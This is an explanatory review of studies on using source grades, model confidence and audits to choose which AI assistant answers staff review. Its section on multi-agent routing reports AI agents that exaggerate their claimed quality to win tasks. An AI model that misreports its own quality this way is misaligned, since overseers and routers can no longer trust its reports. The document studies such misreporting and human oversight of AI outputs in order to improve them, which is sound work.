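*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how search can bias the evidence an agent finds. An agent that finds a supporting document early may search for similar ones and stop before it reaches any opposing evidence. The researchers took 200 questions from medical reviews, with 3,169 studies in all, and scored each study from −1 to 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. They then changed only the order of the studies in the search results.

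The average score of the studies that the agents read shifted by 0.24 when supporting studies were listed first instead of opposing ones. The same evidence was available in both cases, so grading each study individually could not have revealed the shift.

Their correction first predicts the score of every available study, including those the agent never opened. It then uses the prediction errors on the opened studies to adjust the average. An error counts for less if the agent was very likely to open that study, much as a pollster gives less weight to people who are easy to reach. This reduced the effect of the order from 0.24 to 0.15, but the average error only from 0.174 to 0.158. With a public research agent, the error fell much more, by 60%.

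The method requires a fixed set of documents and a log of how likely the agent was to open each one. A company with its own files has the documents, but its assistant may not log those probabilities. An easier option is to run a second search for evidence against the answer before releasing it, as Singha Roy and colleagues did when checking finished reports. In the supplier example, a search for late deliveries would probably find the warehouse records.

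### Copies and AI-written pages

A false claim can earn a high grade when several sources agree on it only because they all copied it from one place. Methods that look for shared mistakes can detect some copying, but they need other evidence that a claim is wrong, and on an obscure subject there may be none.

Einarsson and colleagues cite a 2025 NewsGuard audit of a Kremlin-linked network of websites that published millions of articles a year, apparently for machines to read. Leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of the tested responses. Later research attributed chatbots' citations of these sites mainly to niche questions with little reliable coverage, rather than to general contamination of the web.

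The results from 2026 are mixed. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. The following month, *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (Euronews, 2026) reported on chatbots that still used content from sanctioned Russian state outlets. An operator can limit the damage by counting agreement between sites only if at least one of them has a good record of its own and did not get the claim from the others.

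AI-written pages make it harder to tell where a claim originated. In the Icelandic test, the website the assistant cited most was a fact-checking project that used a language model to compile material. Reviewers flagged 10% of the citations to it, a smaller share than for many opinion sites. But the project also supplied the list of trusted websites and the material for the test questions, and the researchers acknowledge that its biases could have carried over to their system.

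The same thing can happen inside a company. Suppose the assistant misreads the contract and answers 80 days instead of 60, and an employee pastes this into an approved wiki page. The next time someone asks, the assistant finds the page and gives the same answer, now with the wiki's high grade. If the company treats the page as independent support, it counts the same misreading as evidence twice.

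To prevent this, the company should mark AI-written text when someone saves it and store the chain of sources behind it. The wiki page's claim would then keep the grade of the original answer and could not count as support for that answer. An employee who checks the contract and confirms the number could raise the grade, but merely approving the page should not raise it.

### When should a grade expire?

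Even a careful source can become unreliable as the world changes. Experts wrote and approved the Icelandic service's articles between 2011 and 2013, and nobody had updated them since. All 18 flags on them were for outdated information. A high grade based on an article's accuracy in 2012 is weak evidence that it describes Iceland's position correctly in 2026.

Some claims go out of date faster than others. The date Iceland first applied to join the EU won't change, but a government's position on membership may change after the next election. A company could therefore set a separate expiry period for each kind of claim, such as one month for prices and one year for internal procedures. It should also recheck any grade after an event that could affect it, such as a supplier signing a new contract.

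Sources can also disappear. Seo and colleagues found that 2.1–15.5% of citations, depending on the model, led to pages that nobody could open. One model cited a US government climate assessment on a website that had closed months earlier. The assessment would have received the highest score for suitability, but a reader could no longer check the claim. Saving a dated copy of each cited page solves this, if the company also checks for a newer version.

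The assistant's choice of sources can change without a new model. In its 287 web answers, the Icelandic system never cited RÚV, the country's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In separate runs a few days apart, the researchers gave the same model the same questions and search tool, with a nearly identical prompt that required a structured list of citations. The model cited RÚV 50 times with the list of trusted sites and 50 times without it. ISNAD already treats a model with a new prompt as a new narrator, and this result is a good reason to do the same when the output format or search settings change.

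## Which signal finds more errors for reviewers?

A direct comparison would score the same outputs by source grade and by the model's confidence, have reviewers check the lowest-scoring outputs under each, and count the errors they found. Studies of review rules usually compare confidence scores only with each other. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), for example, covers token probabilities, a model's rating of its own answer and a second model's verdict, but no score based on where an answer came from.

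A few studies come closer, but none compares a grade based only on source reliability with a model's stated confidence on naturally occurring errors at the same review budget. In the largest, a score that used past outcomes found more errors than confidence alone.

### Past corrections in an accounting system

Sinha and Pandey studied software that predicts the vendor, account and other categories for each financial transaction. A bookkeeper then confirms or corrects the prediction. Their logs contain 541,621 reviews by 483 bookkeepers over six months, and 29% of the reviews were corrections.

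The researchers used the logs to train a score that estimates the chance that a bookkeeper will confirm a prediction. Its inputs include how often bookkeepers had confirmed earlier predictions for the same vendor, category and business. It also uses the model's raw confidence, how unusual the amount is for that vendor, and whether the model named a vendor and an account. The past confirmation rates are track records like those behind a source grade, but they describe the prediction's subject rather than a document it came from.

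The table compares the two scores on businesses excluded from the training data. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Raw confidence | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.662 | 0.845 |
| Corrections missed when people review 20% | 36.3% | 29.1% |
| Corrections found in 200 reviews, per 1,000 transactions | 166 | 185 |
| Corrections left among the 800 released | 95 | 76 |

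Reviewers using the learned score find 19 more corrections in the same number of reviews (200). The error rate among released transactions falls from 11.9% to 9.5%, which is useful but a smaller improvement than one would expect from the AUROC figures.

The AUROC for raw confidence also fits poorly with the other results. If the lowest-scoring fifth contains 63.7% of the corrections, the AUROC should be about 0.80 even if confidence orders the remaining transactions at random. For the AUROC to be 0.662, as reported, confidence would have to rank those transactions far worse than chance. The same calculation for the learned score gives 0.84, almost exactly the reported figure. The two results for raw confidence may come from different sets of transactions, so the counts at the 20% budget are probably the better guide.

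Even those counts don't compare track records directly with confidence, because raw confidence is one of the learned score's inputs. Sinha and Pandey don't report how well the past confirmation rates would perform alone. The rate for each business can't have helped in this test, because the test businesses were new to the score and it used the training data average for all of them. The gain must have come from the vendor and category records, the amounts and the other inputs.

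Sinha and Pandey's own results suggest that the gain comes from more information, although they attribute it to better calibration. When they recalibrated raw confidence without adding information, its AUROC rose only from 0.662 to 0.672.

The study also treats the bookkeeper's decision as the truth, so a wrong prediction counts as right if a bookkeeper confirms it. Corrections can be wrong too. In one group of 577 bookkeeper-client pairs, colleagues later overturned about 95% of the corrections. A score trained on these decisions partly learns which predictions bookkeepers tend to change, and may get credit for predicting the bookkeepers' mistakes.

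Both authors work for Docyt, which sells the system, and the results come from this one product. The raw confidence is an internal number from the product's prediction model, so the study also provides little evidence about a language model that writes a confidence such as "95%" in its answer.

### A test with planted errors

Raja tested ISNAD's source grades on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. He treated the original text as correct and simulated each claim passing through one of two scraping programs, then one of two models that added it to the knowledge base. Each scraper and model corrupted a fixed share of claims, for example by swapping digits, flipping a sign or dropping a "not". The rates were 1% and 18% for the scrapers, and 2% and 15% for the models. Raja used 30% of the claims to set the grades and the other 14,001 to test them.

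ISNAD served no corrupted claims, but it released only 4.8% of the claims, or about 670. The confidence rule had a served error of 15–16% whether it released 20% of the claims or 90%. A system can easily avoid errors by releasing very little, so a fair comparison needs equal coverage. ISNAD couldn't reach even 20% coverage, so Raja claims no advantage for it.

The confidence score could not have helped reviewers find errors. A program, not a model, calculated it before the test corrupted any claims, based on whether the claim contained a formula character, plus a pseudo-random amount. The average score was 0.853 for corrupted claims and 0.848 for clean ones. Sorting by this score is effectively random, so the test provides no evidence about real model confidence.

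The grades probably contributed little to ISNAD's zero errors. Even the best scraper and the best model together corrupt about 3% of claims, so about 20 of 670 claims would be corrupted. Something other than the grades must have caught these. Raja also varied how much adverse evidence it took to lower a grade. At the two loosest settings, the system recovered none of the four steps' true grades but still served no errors. The most likely explanation is the simulated reviewer, who resolved every reviewed claim correctly. Raja notes that coverage was limited to roughly the review budget, so this reviewer may have checked many of the released claims.

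For a company with limited staff time, how often a review finds an error matters more. Across those settings, 11–15% of the reviewed claims were corrupted, compared with about 16% of all claims, so reviewers would have done at least as well by choosing claims at random. One reason is that ISNAD had quarantined 4,057 claims for passing through a step with a rejected grade, nearly always the model that corrupted 15% of its claims. Most of the quarantined claims were therefore probably sound, but nobody reviewed them. The same grades might have given better results if ISNAD had sent those claims to the reviewer.

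The grading itself worked for three of the four steps. The system started without a grade for the model with the 15% fault rate and correctly rejected it in 49 of 50 combinations of subject and test run. It never graded the scraper with the 18% fault rate, which Raja says appeared too rarely in the data used to set grades.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with Raja's statement that he assigned the steps uniformly at random. With two scrapers, each should have handled about half the claims. The weaker model should also have handled about 7,000 of the test claims, but ISNAD quarantined only 4,057. The assignment was probably uneven in practice. More evidence did not reliably help either. When Raja increased the checks per grade from 20 to 40, coverage fell from 10.0% to 5.9% because the rules penalised good steps too heavily for a few errors.

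### When a program reads the document

Invoices and forms allow a closer comparison, because a program can check each extracted value against the page. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) had GPT-4o extract fields such as dates and tax numbers from invoices. GPT-4o got 26.6% of the fields wrong, and Kumar compared several ways of predicting which ones.

The simplest signals were the model's stated confidence, its average token probability and the agreement among five samples. Kumar also trained classifiers on 1,072 labelled fields. One used token probabilities and how widely the model spread its probability over alternatives. Another used only signals from optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns an image of a page into text. These included the software's confidence in the characters in the relevant area and whether the extracted value appeared in the OCR text.

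In the table, the last column averages the served error over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

| Signal | AUROC | Average served error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.146 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 | 0.145 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.744 | 0.138 |
| Classifier trained on token probabilities | 0.880 | 0.076 |
| Classifier trained on OCR signals | 0.896 | 0.079 |

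A classifier trained on the model's own token probabilities does almost as well as the one trained on OCR signals, and slightly better on average served error. Most of the large improvement from the first row to the last therefore seems to come from learning from past errors rather than from using evidence outside the model. The remaining difference between the two classifiers could easily be chance, because only about 71 of the 267 fields in the test set were wrong.

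Kumar works for a company that sells document software and reports that the full system, which combines many signals, reaches 99.1% accuracy with 80% of fields automated. Those figures can't all be right. Even if every review found an error, the served error would be

(0.266 − 0.20 × 1) / 0.80 = 0.083,

so accuracy could be at most 91.7%. The 99.1% may describe a smaller group of the most confident fields.

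OCR signals are also only distantly related to a source grade. They describe how well one step worked on one part of a page, while a source grade reflects how often the document or program has been right before. OCR signals have an advantage over a document's grade because they can differ between two values from the same invoice, but they can't show that the invoice itself is wrong. The OCR program's certainty is a form of model confidence, though it comes from a different model.

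*VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such signals still work on new kinds of documents. Gemini 3 Flash extracted the values, and a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, marked where each value appeared on the page. The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether the value was right and whether the marked location was right. One classifier used the smaller model's internal activations, and another compared the value with OCR text from the marked area. Both also used the smaller model's token probabilities.

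The table shows their AUROC on documents like those in training and on two new types of form.

| | Familiar documents | New: shareholding notices | New: registration forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value right: activations | 0.924 | 0.591 | 0.814 |
| Value right: OCR check | 0.906 | 0.614 | 0.769 |
| Location right: activations | 0.861 | 0.598 | 0.697 |
| Location right: OCR check | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.765 |

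On familiar documents, the activations did better both times. On the new forms, the OCR check was clearly better at judging locations, but the results for values were mixed. For locations on the new forms, the classifier with activations did worse than one that used token probabilities alone.

The activations still contained the information, but its relation to errors had changed. Harikrishnan and colleagues took the classifier that used all the signals and trained it further on about 120 labelled fields from each new form type. Its AUROC for locations then rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on the notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the registration forms.

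A company that compares signals only on its existing files could therefore pick one that fails when a new supplier uses a different form. But this study doesn't test the answering model's own confidence either, because the activations and token probabilities came from the model that marked the locations.

### A counterexample from RAG

In one RAG test, model confidence beat signals based on the retrieved documents. *AB-RAG* (2026) describes a system that retrieves more passages when its confidence in an answer is low, and tests three signals separately. The first is the model's certainty, taken from token probabilities or from agreement between three samples. The second is how similar the answer is to the retrieved text. The third is how widely the passages' relevance scores vary, on the theory that a good search separates useful passages from useless ones.

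The table gives the AUROC of each signal. The first three columns of figures are for HotpotQA and the last is for TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

| Signal | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Claude Haiku | Claude Haiku (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model certainty | 0.607 | 0.651 | 0.769 | 0.776 |
| Similarity to the text | 0.517 | 0.568 | 0.353 | 0.374 |
| Spread of relevance scores | 0.429 | 0.550 | 0.572 | 0.594 |

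Model certainty had the highest AUROC in all four tests. For Claude Haiku, similarity to the text was worse than guessing, probably because comparing a two-word answer with a long passage mostly measures their difference in length.

Part of the high AUROC for the model's certainty may reflect how answers were worded rather than whether they were true, because the test required an exact match. For example, "Wichita, Kansas" counted as wrong when the expected answer was "Wichita". If Claude words a correct answer differently in each sample, agreement between samples falls, and the answer is also more likely to be marked wrong.

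Both document signals measure how well the passages fit the question or the answer, not how accurate their sources have been in the past, and a false page can fit both perfectly. But a source grade might have done no better here, because the passages came from large pools of similar encyclopaedic text and would probably have had nearly the same grade.

A passage's relevance also doesn't determine whether the answer is right. *Sufficient Context* (2024) examined whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question. Models often made up answers even when the text was sufficient, and in many cases answered correctly when it wasn't.

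### Does the model know something that its record doesn't?

The case for using a model's confidence is stronger if the model can predict its own mistakes better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models to predict whether an answer is right. Llama 3 70B, trained to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, made the right prediction 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to predict Llama's results, was right 78.2% of the time, so Llama evidently had no advantage in predicting its own performance.

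The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on eight models' marked answers to multiple-choice questions. They compared its predictions with each answering model's P(True) rating of its own answer. For Llama 3 70B, the AUROC was 0.849 with the trained predictor and 0.584 with the model's own rating. If the company can tolerate errors in 5% of released answers, the predictor would let it release 30 percentage points more of Llama's answers.

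The gap was much smaller for a stronger model. On Qwen3-32B, whose answers were not in the training data, the predictor scored 0.877 and the model's own estimate 0.861. An operator who compares source grades only with the confidence of an old or weak model may therefore overestimate the grades' advantage.

These results support learning from past outcomes, but they don't show that a model's track record alone is enough. The predictor reads the answer and can use its own knowledge to judge it. When Xiao and colleagues removed the name of the answering model, AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, so most of what the predictor had learned was evidently not the reputation of particular models. The models also answered from memory, so the study had no documents to grade.

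### Claimed quality and verified quality

Track records matter more when several AI agents compete for work. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, considers systems in which each agent publishes a quality score and a router sends each task to the agent with the highest one. An agent that exaggerates gets more work, so Prakash proposes labelling each score as claimed by the agent, measured by the system on earlier tasks, verified by a trusted third party, or produced by an outside benchmark.

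In the main simulation, ten agents had true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported it almost honestly, while three overstated it by 0.35 to 0.45 and had the highest claims. The router chose one of those three every time. Average output quality was 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by verified quality.

Prakash repeated the simulation in 36 settings, varying the number of agents, the share who were dishonest and how much those agents exaggerated. Choosing by claimed quality did worse than choosing at random in ten settings, mostly those where at least 30% of agents were dishonest and exaggerated a lot.

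The "verified" score in these simulations was the agent's true quality, so the 0.95 is what a perfect record could achieve. A real record contains sampling error and can become outdated. An agent that got 33 of 40 tasks right might have a true success rate of 70% or 90%.

In a test with real models, a router chose among three agents on ten reasoning tasks: Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a second Haiku restricted to one or two sentences. The restricted Haiku claimed the highest quality. Answers averaged 8.90 out of 10 when the router chose by claimed quality, and 9.30 when it chose by verified quality or at random. That is a difference of only 4 points in total over the ten tasks. Sonnet was also the judge, so it marked its own answers whenever the router chose by verified quality. Choosing by verified quality only tied with choosing at random, which suggests that the tasks or the marking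 could barely distinguish the agents.

Prakash's experiments concern which agent gets a task, but a similar problem arises when a company puts finished answers from two assistants in one review queue. Suppose one assistant states 95% confidence and is right 80% of the time, while the other states 85% and is right 92% of the time. If reviewers check only answers with stated confidence below 90%, they check every answer from the more accurate assistant and none from the other. This can happen even if neither assistant is dishonest. The company can fix it by recalibrating each assistant's confidence separately, which requires a record of how often each one has been right.

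### What a fair test would look like

The company in the earlier examples could run the missing experiment with its own assistant, which answers 1,000 questions a week. The experiment would need two periods, one to build the scores and one to compare them.

In the first period, staff check a random sample of answers. If they checked only answers with low confidence, each source's record would be based on its most doubtful answers. The company uses the results to calculate how often each document, processing step and type of question has led to a right answer. It uses the same results to recalibrate the model's confidence or train a classifier on its token probabilities. Both signals need the same training data because training can greatly improve a signal. In Kumar's results, it raised the AUROC of token probabilities from 0.705 to 0.880. Unlike the accounting score, the source grade must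 not use the model's confidence as an input.

The company should test more than one form of confidence, including a number the model states, token probabilities where available, and agreement between repeated samples. It should collect them from the model it uses, at the time of each answer. It should freeze both scores before the second period begins.

For each new week, the company then makes two lists, one of the 200 answers with the lowest source grades and one of the 200 with the lowest confidence. When answers tie for the last places, it picks among them at random. Staff check every answer on either list, at most 400 in total, without knowing which list it came from. By also checking a random sample of the remaining answers, the company can estimate how many errors both signals missed. A third list of 200 answers picked at random would provide a baseline.

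The comparison should use naturally occurring errors, and staff should check answers against evidence from outside the system. To check a notice period, for example, they need to find the contract currently in force, not just confirm that the assistant copied the retrieved file correctly. Otherwise, an answer from a superseded draft will be marked correct, and the source grade's flag won't count as catching an error.

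One week may not be enough to tell which signal finds more errors. Suppose the source grade's list contains 50 of the week's 100 errors and the confidence list contains 40, with 25 errors on both. The comparison then depends on the 25 errors that are only on the grade's list and the 15 that are only on the confidence list. If the signals were equally good, each of these 40 errors would be equally likely to be on either list, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. After four weeks with the same proportions, the split would be 100 to 60, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 500 tests.

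That calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but one bad file can cause many of them. If 20 wrong answers come from the same old price list, a low grade for that file flags them all. This is a benefit, but it is evidence about only one file. The company should repeat the calculation, leaving out each large group of errors from the same file in turn, to see whether the result depends on a single file.

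The signal that finds more errors overall could still find fewer in some subjects or types of document. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), the AUROC of model confidence was 0.891 on general academic questions, 0.781 on medical licensing questions and 0.506 on a harder medical set. The company should therefore report results separately for contracts, tax and other subjects, and for familiar and new types of document. It should also record whether each error began in the document, in a processing step or in the model's reading, since the two signals may catch different kinds of error.

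Source grades and model confidence may also overlap. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) reports confidence scores of typically 0.85–0.95 for information from formal medical letters and settlement documents, compared with 0.65–0.80 for phone transcripts and claimants' first statements. If source grades rank these documents the same way, reviewers will get many of the same answers to check whichever signal they use. Comparing answers within one type of document would show what confidence adds to the source grade.

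Finally, the company should count the errors found after different numbers of reviews, such as 50, 100, 200 and 300, because the better signal may change with the number. AUROC alone can be badly misleading. In one setting reported by Harikrishnan and colleagues, a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.980, but only 1.9% of the locations it judged were right, and the system could automatically accept just 1% of fields. A company in that position would still have to review almost everything, despite the high AUROC.

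## How can source grades and confidence be combined and shown to reviewers?

Suppose the company has both signals for its 1,000 weekly answers, of which 100 are wrong. Low confidence flags 50 wrong answers and 150 right ones. A low source grade flags 60 wrong answers and 140 right ones. This week, staff have time for only 100 reviews. An answer with both flags is more likely to be wrong than an answer with one, and Bayes' theorem shows by how much:

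odds of error after both signals = odds before × likelihood ratio for confidence × likelihood ratio for source grade.

A likelihood ratio is the rate at which a signal appears on wrong answers divided by the rate at which it appears on right ones. Low confidence appears on 50 of the 100 wrong answers and 150 of the 900 right ones, so its ratio is 0.5 / 0.167 = 3. For a low source grade, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.156 = 3.86. The absence of either signal is also evidence, with a ratio of 0.6 for confidence and 0.47 for the source grade.

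Before either signal, the odds of error are 1 to 9. When both signals flag an output, the odds rise to 1/9 × 3 × 3.86 = 1.29, a probability of 56%. The same calculation gives the expected numbers for all four groups.

| Confidence | Source grade | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 53 | 30 | 56% |
| High | Low | 147 | 30 | 20% |
| Low | High | 147 | 20 | 14% |
| High | High | 653 | 20 | 3% |

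To use both signals, staff first review the 53 answers with both a low source grade and low confidence, then review 47 picked at random from those with only a low source grade. This finds about 40 errors, 30 in the first group and 10 in the second. The next table compares this method with the alternatives at three budgets.

| Reviews | Random choice | Confidence | Source grade | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
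| 100 | 10 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 200 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 300 | 30 | 56 | 65 | 74 |

If reviewers check 200 answers, combining the source grade with confidence finds no more errors than using the grade alone, because the 200 most doubtful answers are the same 200 that have low grades. Finer scores would usually avoid this, since confidence could then move some answers past others with a slightly lower grade.

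With 100 reviews, the served error is 8.3% for confidence, 7.8% for the source grade and 6.7% for both.

### When the signals overlap

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the source grade and the model's confidence are independent given whether the answer is right. Among right answers, a low grade must be equally common whether confidence is high or low, and the same must hold among wrong answers. A bad scan or the word "draft" in a header can break this rule if it lowers both the document's grade and the model's confidence.

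In the extreme case, low confidence and a low source grade flag exactly the same 200 answers. Staff who can review 100 answers then find 30 errors, no more than they would using the source grade alone. Answers with both flags are wrong 30% of the time, but the formula would give 62%.

The company can test for overlap on a random sample of checked answers. If the flags were independent, about 23 of the 900 right answers in the example would have both. If the estimate from the sample is 80, the formula overstates the combined evidence from the two flags.

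With two yes-or-no flags, the company doesn't need the formula, because staff can check a sample from each of the four groups and count the errors. But five levels of each signal would make 25 groups, many of them too small to measure. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is a good compromise. Like the formula, it adds up the evidence, but it learns the weights from past verdicts, so it can give less weight to a signal that overlaps with another. Sinha and Pandey's accounting score also learned from past reviews how to combine several inputs.

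Agreement among several answers from the same model is a poor third signal to add to source grades and confidence. Yorke had eight configurations of GPT-4o sort about 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. All eight agreed on 908 questions, but their label differed from the human coders' on 191 of those. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but a formula that treated the eight answers as independent would have rated all 908 labels as almost certain to be correct.

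### When to keep them apart

A single probability is enough to rank answers, but a reviewer also needs to know what to check. If the assistant has low confidence in its reading of the signed contract, the reviewer should reread the clauses. If it is confident but relied on a colleague's summary, the reviewer has to find the contract, which may take much longer.

*BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) describes a system in which language models collect facts about battery experiments, such as a cell's chemistry, first from a dataset's web page and then from the accompanying paper. For each fact, the reviewer sees the proposed value, a word-for-word quotation, its source and the model's confidence as separate items. A program rejects any value whose quotation doesn't occur in the source. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, this check can't detect errors in the source itself, but the record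 at least shows where they came from.

They also say that reviewers see both values when the web page and the paper disagree. But in the published algorithm, if the model had low confidence in the web page's value and has more in the paper's, the paper's value replaces it and the program doesn't flag a conflict. So if the model confidently misreads the paper, the wrong value could replace a correct one from the web page, which the system consults first.

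### What an error costs

Sorting answers by probability of error treats all errors as equally serious. Suppose a review costs €5, a wrong notice period costs the company €2,000 on average, and a wrong closing time for the canteen costs €2. If a contract answer with no flags is wrong 3% of the time, releasing it unreviewed costs €60 on average, so a review is worthwhile. A canteen answer with both flags has an expected cost of about €1, so staff should release it without review. If reviews differ in length, the company should start with the answers that have the highest expected cost per minute of review.

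*BatteryLake* uses a simpler version of this idea. It sets a strict confidence threshold for a few critical facts, such as chemistry and capacity, so that people almost always review them. It sets a looser threshold for minor descriptive details.

A low overall error rate can hide serious errors. In *DelistBench* (2026), AI models with web search filled gaps in a database of corporate events, and a risk score decided which records to accept without review. Gemini 3.6 Flash's accepted records had an error rate of 3.7%, mostly because the system was good at confirming that there was no event to record. Among accepted records that involved an event, the models' error rates ranged from 44% to 71%. A company that cares most about those records should set a separate threshold for them.

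### Auditing released answers

In the example, staff who use both signals find 40 errors in 100 reviews, but they learn nothing from those reviews about the 60 errors they released. Staff therefore need to check some released answers at random.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, propose dividing outputs into groups by confidence, checking a random sample from each group, and weighting each result by the group's size:

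estimated error rate = sum over groups of (group's share of outputs × error rate in its sample).

The scores don't need to be calibrated, because they only sort outputs into groups. Source grades, or the four groups in the first table, would work equally well.

How the checks are divided among the groups greatly affects the accuracy of the estimate. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 test questions, of which it had answered 80.5% correctly. With 200 checks spread equally over the groups, the estimate was typically off by 4.6 percentage points. Dividing the checks in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.5 points. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so grouping improved the estimate slightly with proportional checks but made it worse with equal ones.

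Another option is to have a second model do the checking, but people must then check some outputs to measure the second model's mistakes. In one test, only 6 of 56 pairs of models would have needed fewer human checks than a direct audit, and in a harder test none would have.

### Moving the threshold after each error

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use audits to adjust the review threshold continuously. The operator chooses α, the share of all errors that may escape review. People check every output that scores below the threshold, plus a random fraction γ of the rest. Each error they find moves the threshold:

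- an error found below the threshold lowers it by η × α;
- an error found in a random check raises it by η × (1 − γ − α) / γ.

η sets the size of the steps. Suppose 20% of errors may escape and staff check one in 20 of the other outputs at random. An ordinary error lowers the threshold by 0.2η, and one found in a random check raises it by 15η, or 75 times as much. The large step makes sense because an error found in a one-in-20 check represents about 20 errors, most of which nobody saw.

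The score can be confidence, a source grade or a combination, and the guarantee holds even if it is a bad score. A bad score only means more reviews. On average, the share of errors that escape differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / number of errors so far.

With η at 0.01 and 100 errors a week, this limit is 120 / 5,200, or 2.3 percentage points, after a year. After one week it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. It assumes staff handle outputs one at a time. If they process each week's 1,000 answers in one batch, 1/γ becomes 1,000/γ, and the limit is still above 100% after a year.

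The method targets a fixed share of errors that escape review, so the number of reviews can exceed what staff can handle. It assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that every review costs the same. In tests on harmful requests, interview transcripts and labelling tasks, this share was generally close to the target, though two of the method's three versions slightly exceeded it on one set of harmful requests.

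### How audits update the grades

Audit results can also improve the source grades, but adding up the verdicts would give misleading figures. Suppose 130 answers came from one file. Staff reviewed the 30 that the signals had flagged and found 12 errors. They also checked 5 of the other 100 at random and found one error. The raw count is 13 errors in 35 checks, or 37%. But each random check represents 20 answers, so a better estimate is 12 + 20 = 32 errors in 130 answers, or 25%. This estimate is rough, because one more error among the five would have raised it by 15 points.

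New files need a starting grade. The company can treat the overall accuracy of answers as a short track record for each new file, which matters less as staff check more answers from that file. If 90% of all answers are right, a new file starts with 9 right and 1 wrong. If staff then check ten answers from it and find five right, its record becomes 14 right out of 20, or 70%.

Auditors can learn which kinds of output most need checking. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), a program chose which outputs to check from a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system's overall agreement with human annotators was 88%, but it ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the program learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement. A company that does this must record how likely it was to check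 each answer so that it can correct the counts afterwards.

The likelihood ratios and thresholds also need a new audit whenever the prompt changes. In Yorke's test, a rule that sent every output with a score below 0.99 to review flagged 36% of outputs with the standard prompt but only 0.9% when the model reasoned before answering. Part of the difference may be because the program sometimes read the score before the model had reached its final answer. Even so, an operator who changed the prompt without rechecking the threshold would have had almost no outputs reviewed.

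### Source labels and faulty arguments

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise an error when they see one. The display can affect whether they do, and a display that raises trust may make their judgements less accurate.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that people should keep fearing snakes because they always have. Each participant saw one kind of source label on all the comments, or no label. Whatever the label, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

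| Label | Logic of faulty comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Ratings of sound comments averaged 3.84 and barely depended on the label. People who saw no label therefore rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than faulty ones, while those who saw the label "human" rated them only about 0.5 points higher. A favourable label raised trust and made people worse at spotting bad reasoning. Participants were about equally sure of their judgements under every label, so their confidence didn't reveal when their judgement was worse.

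This experiment suggests that a reviewer who sees a high grade may look less closely at the assistant's reasoning, which the grade doesn't measure. Analysts who compared mismatched Admiralty Code grades also put more trust in information they considered less accurate. The experiment doesn't show that grades make reviewers less accurate overall, because its labels carried no information, whereas a good source grade does.

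The labels barely changed how three language models rated the same comments. A model could therefore be a useful second check on reasoning, though source labels changed models' answers considerably in other experiments.

### Colours and citations

In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals edited scripts with an assistant that quoted climate research. In one version, a coloured underline showed how closely each quotation matched its source, with green for a strong match, yellow for a partial one and red for a weak one. Average trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale, and the number of times people hovered over a citation rose from 3.5 to 21.4 per person.

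Most of that increase came from looks at the underlines, which the plain version didn't have. The number of source documents people opened rose only from 1.8 to 2.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. The colours did direct attention to weak matches, which got 3.2 looks each, compared with 0.9 for strong ones. Yellow and red were also good warnings, since Xu and colleagues checked all 84 quotations marked in those colours and found that 79 were wrong. But they didn't measure whether participants noticed the errors, so the study shows that trust and checking increased, but not that judgements improved. A green underline also means only that the words match the source, and one participant complained of outdated sources.

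Citations seem to help most when they let people repeat the check. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested citations that show how a chatbot calculated a figure. For the claim that 31.3% of shoppers abandoned their carts, a panel shows that the chatbot selected mobile users in South Africa, found that 67.3% had added an item and 36% had reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

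In an experiment with 90 people, all the claims were correct, and participants rated them as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another experiment with 90 people, some claims were wrong, and participants rated those as less accurate with citations than with program code or no explanation. Perceived accuracy moved in the right direction in both experiments, which a general rise in trust couldn't have produced.

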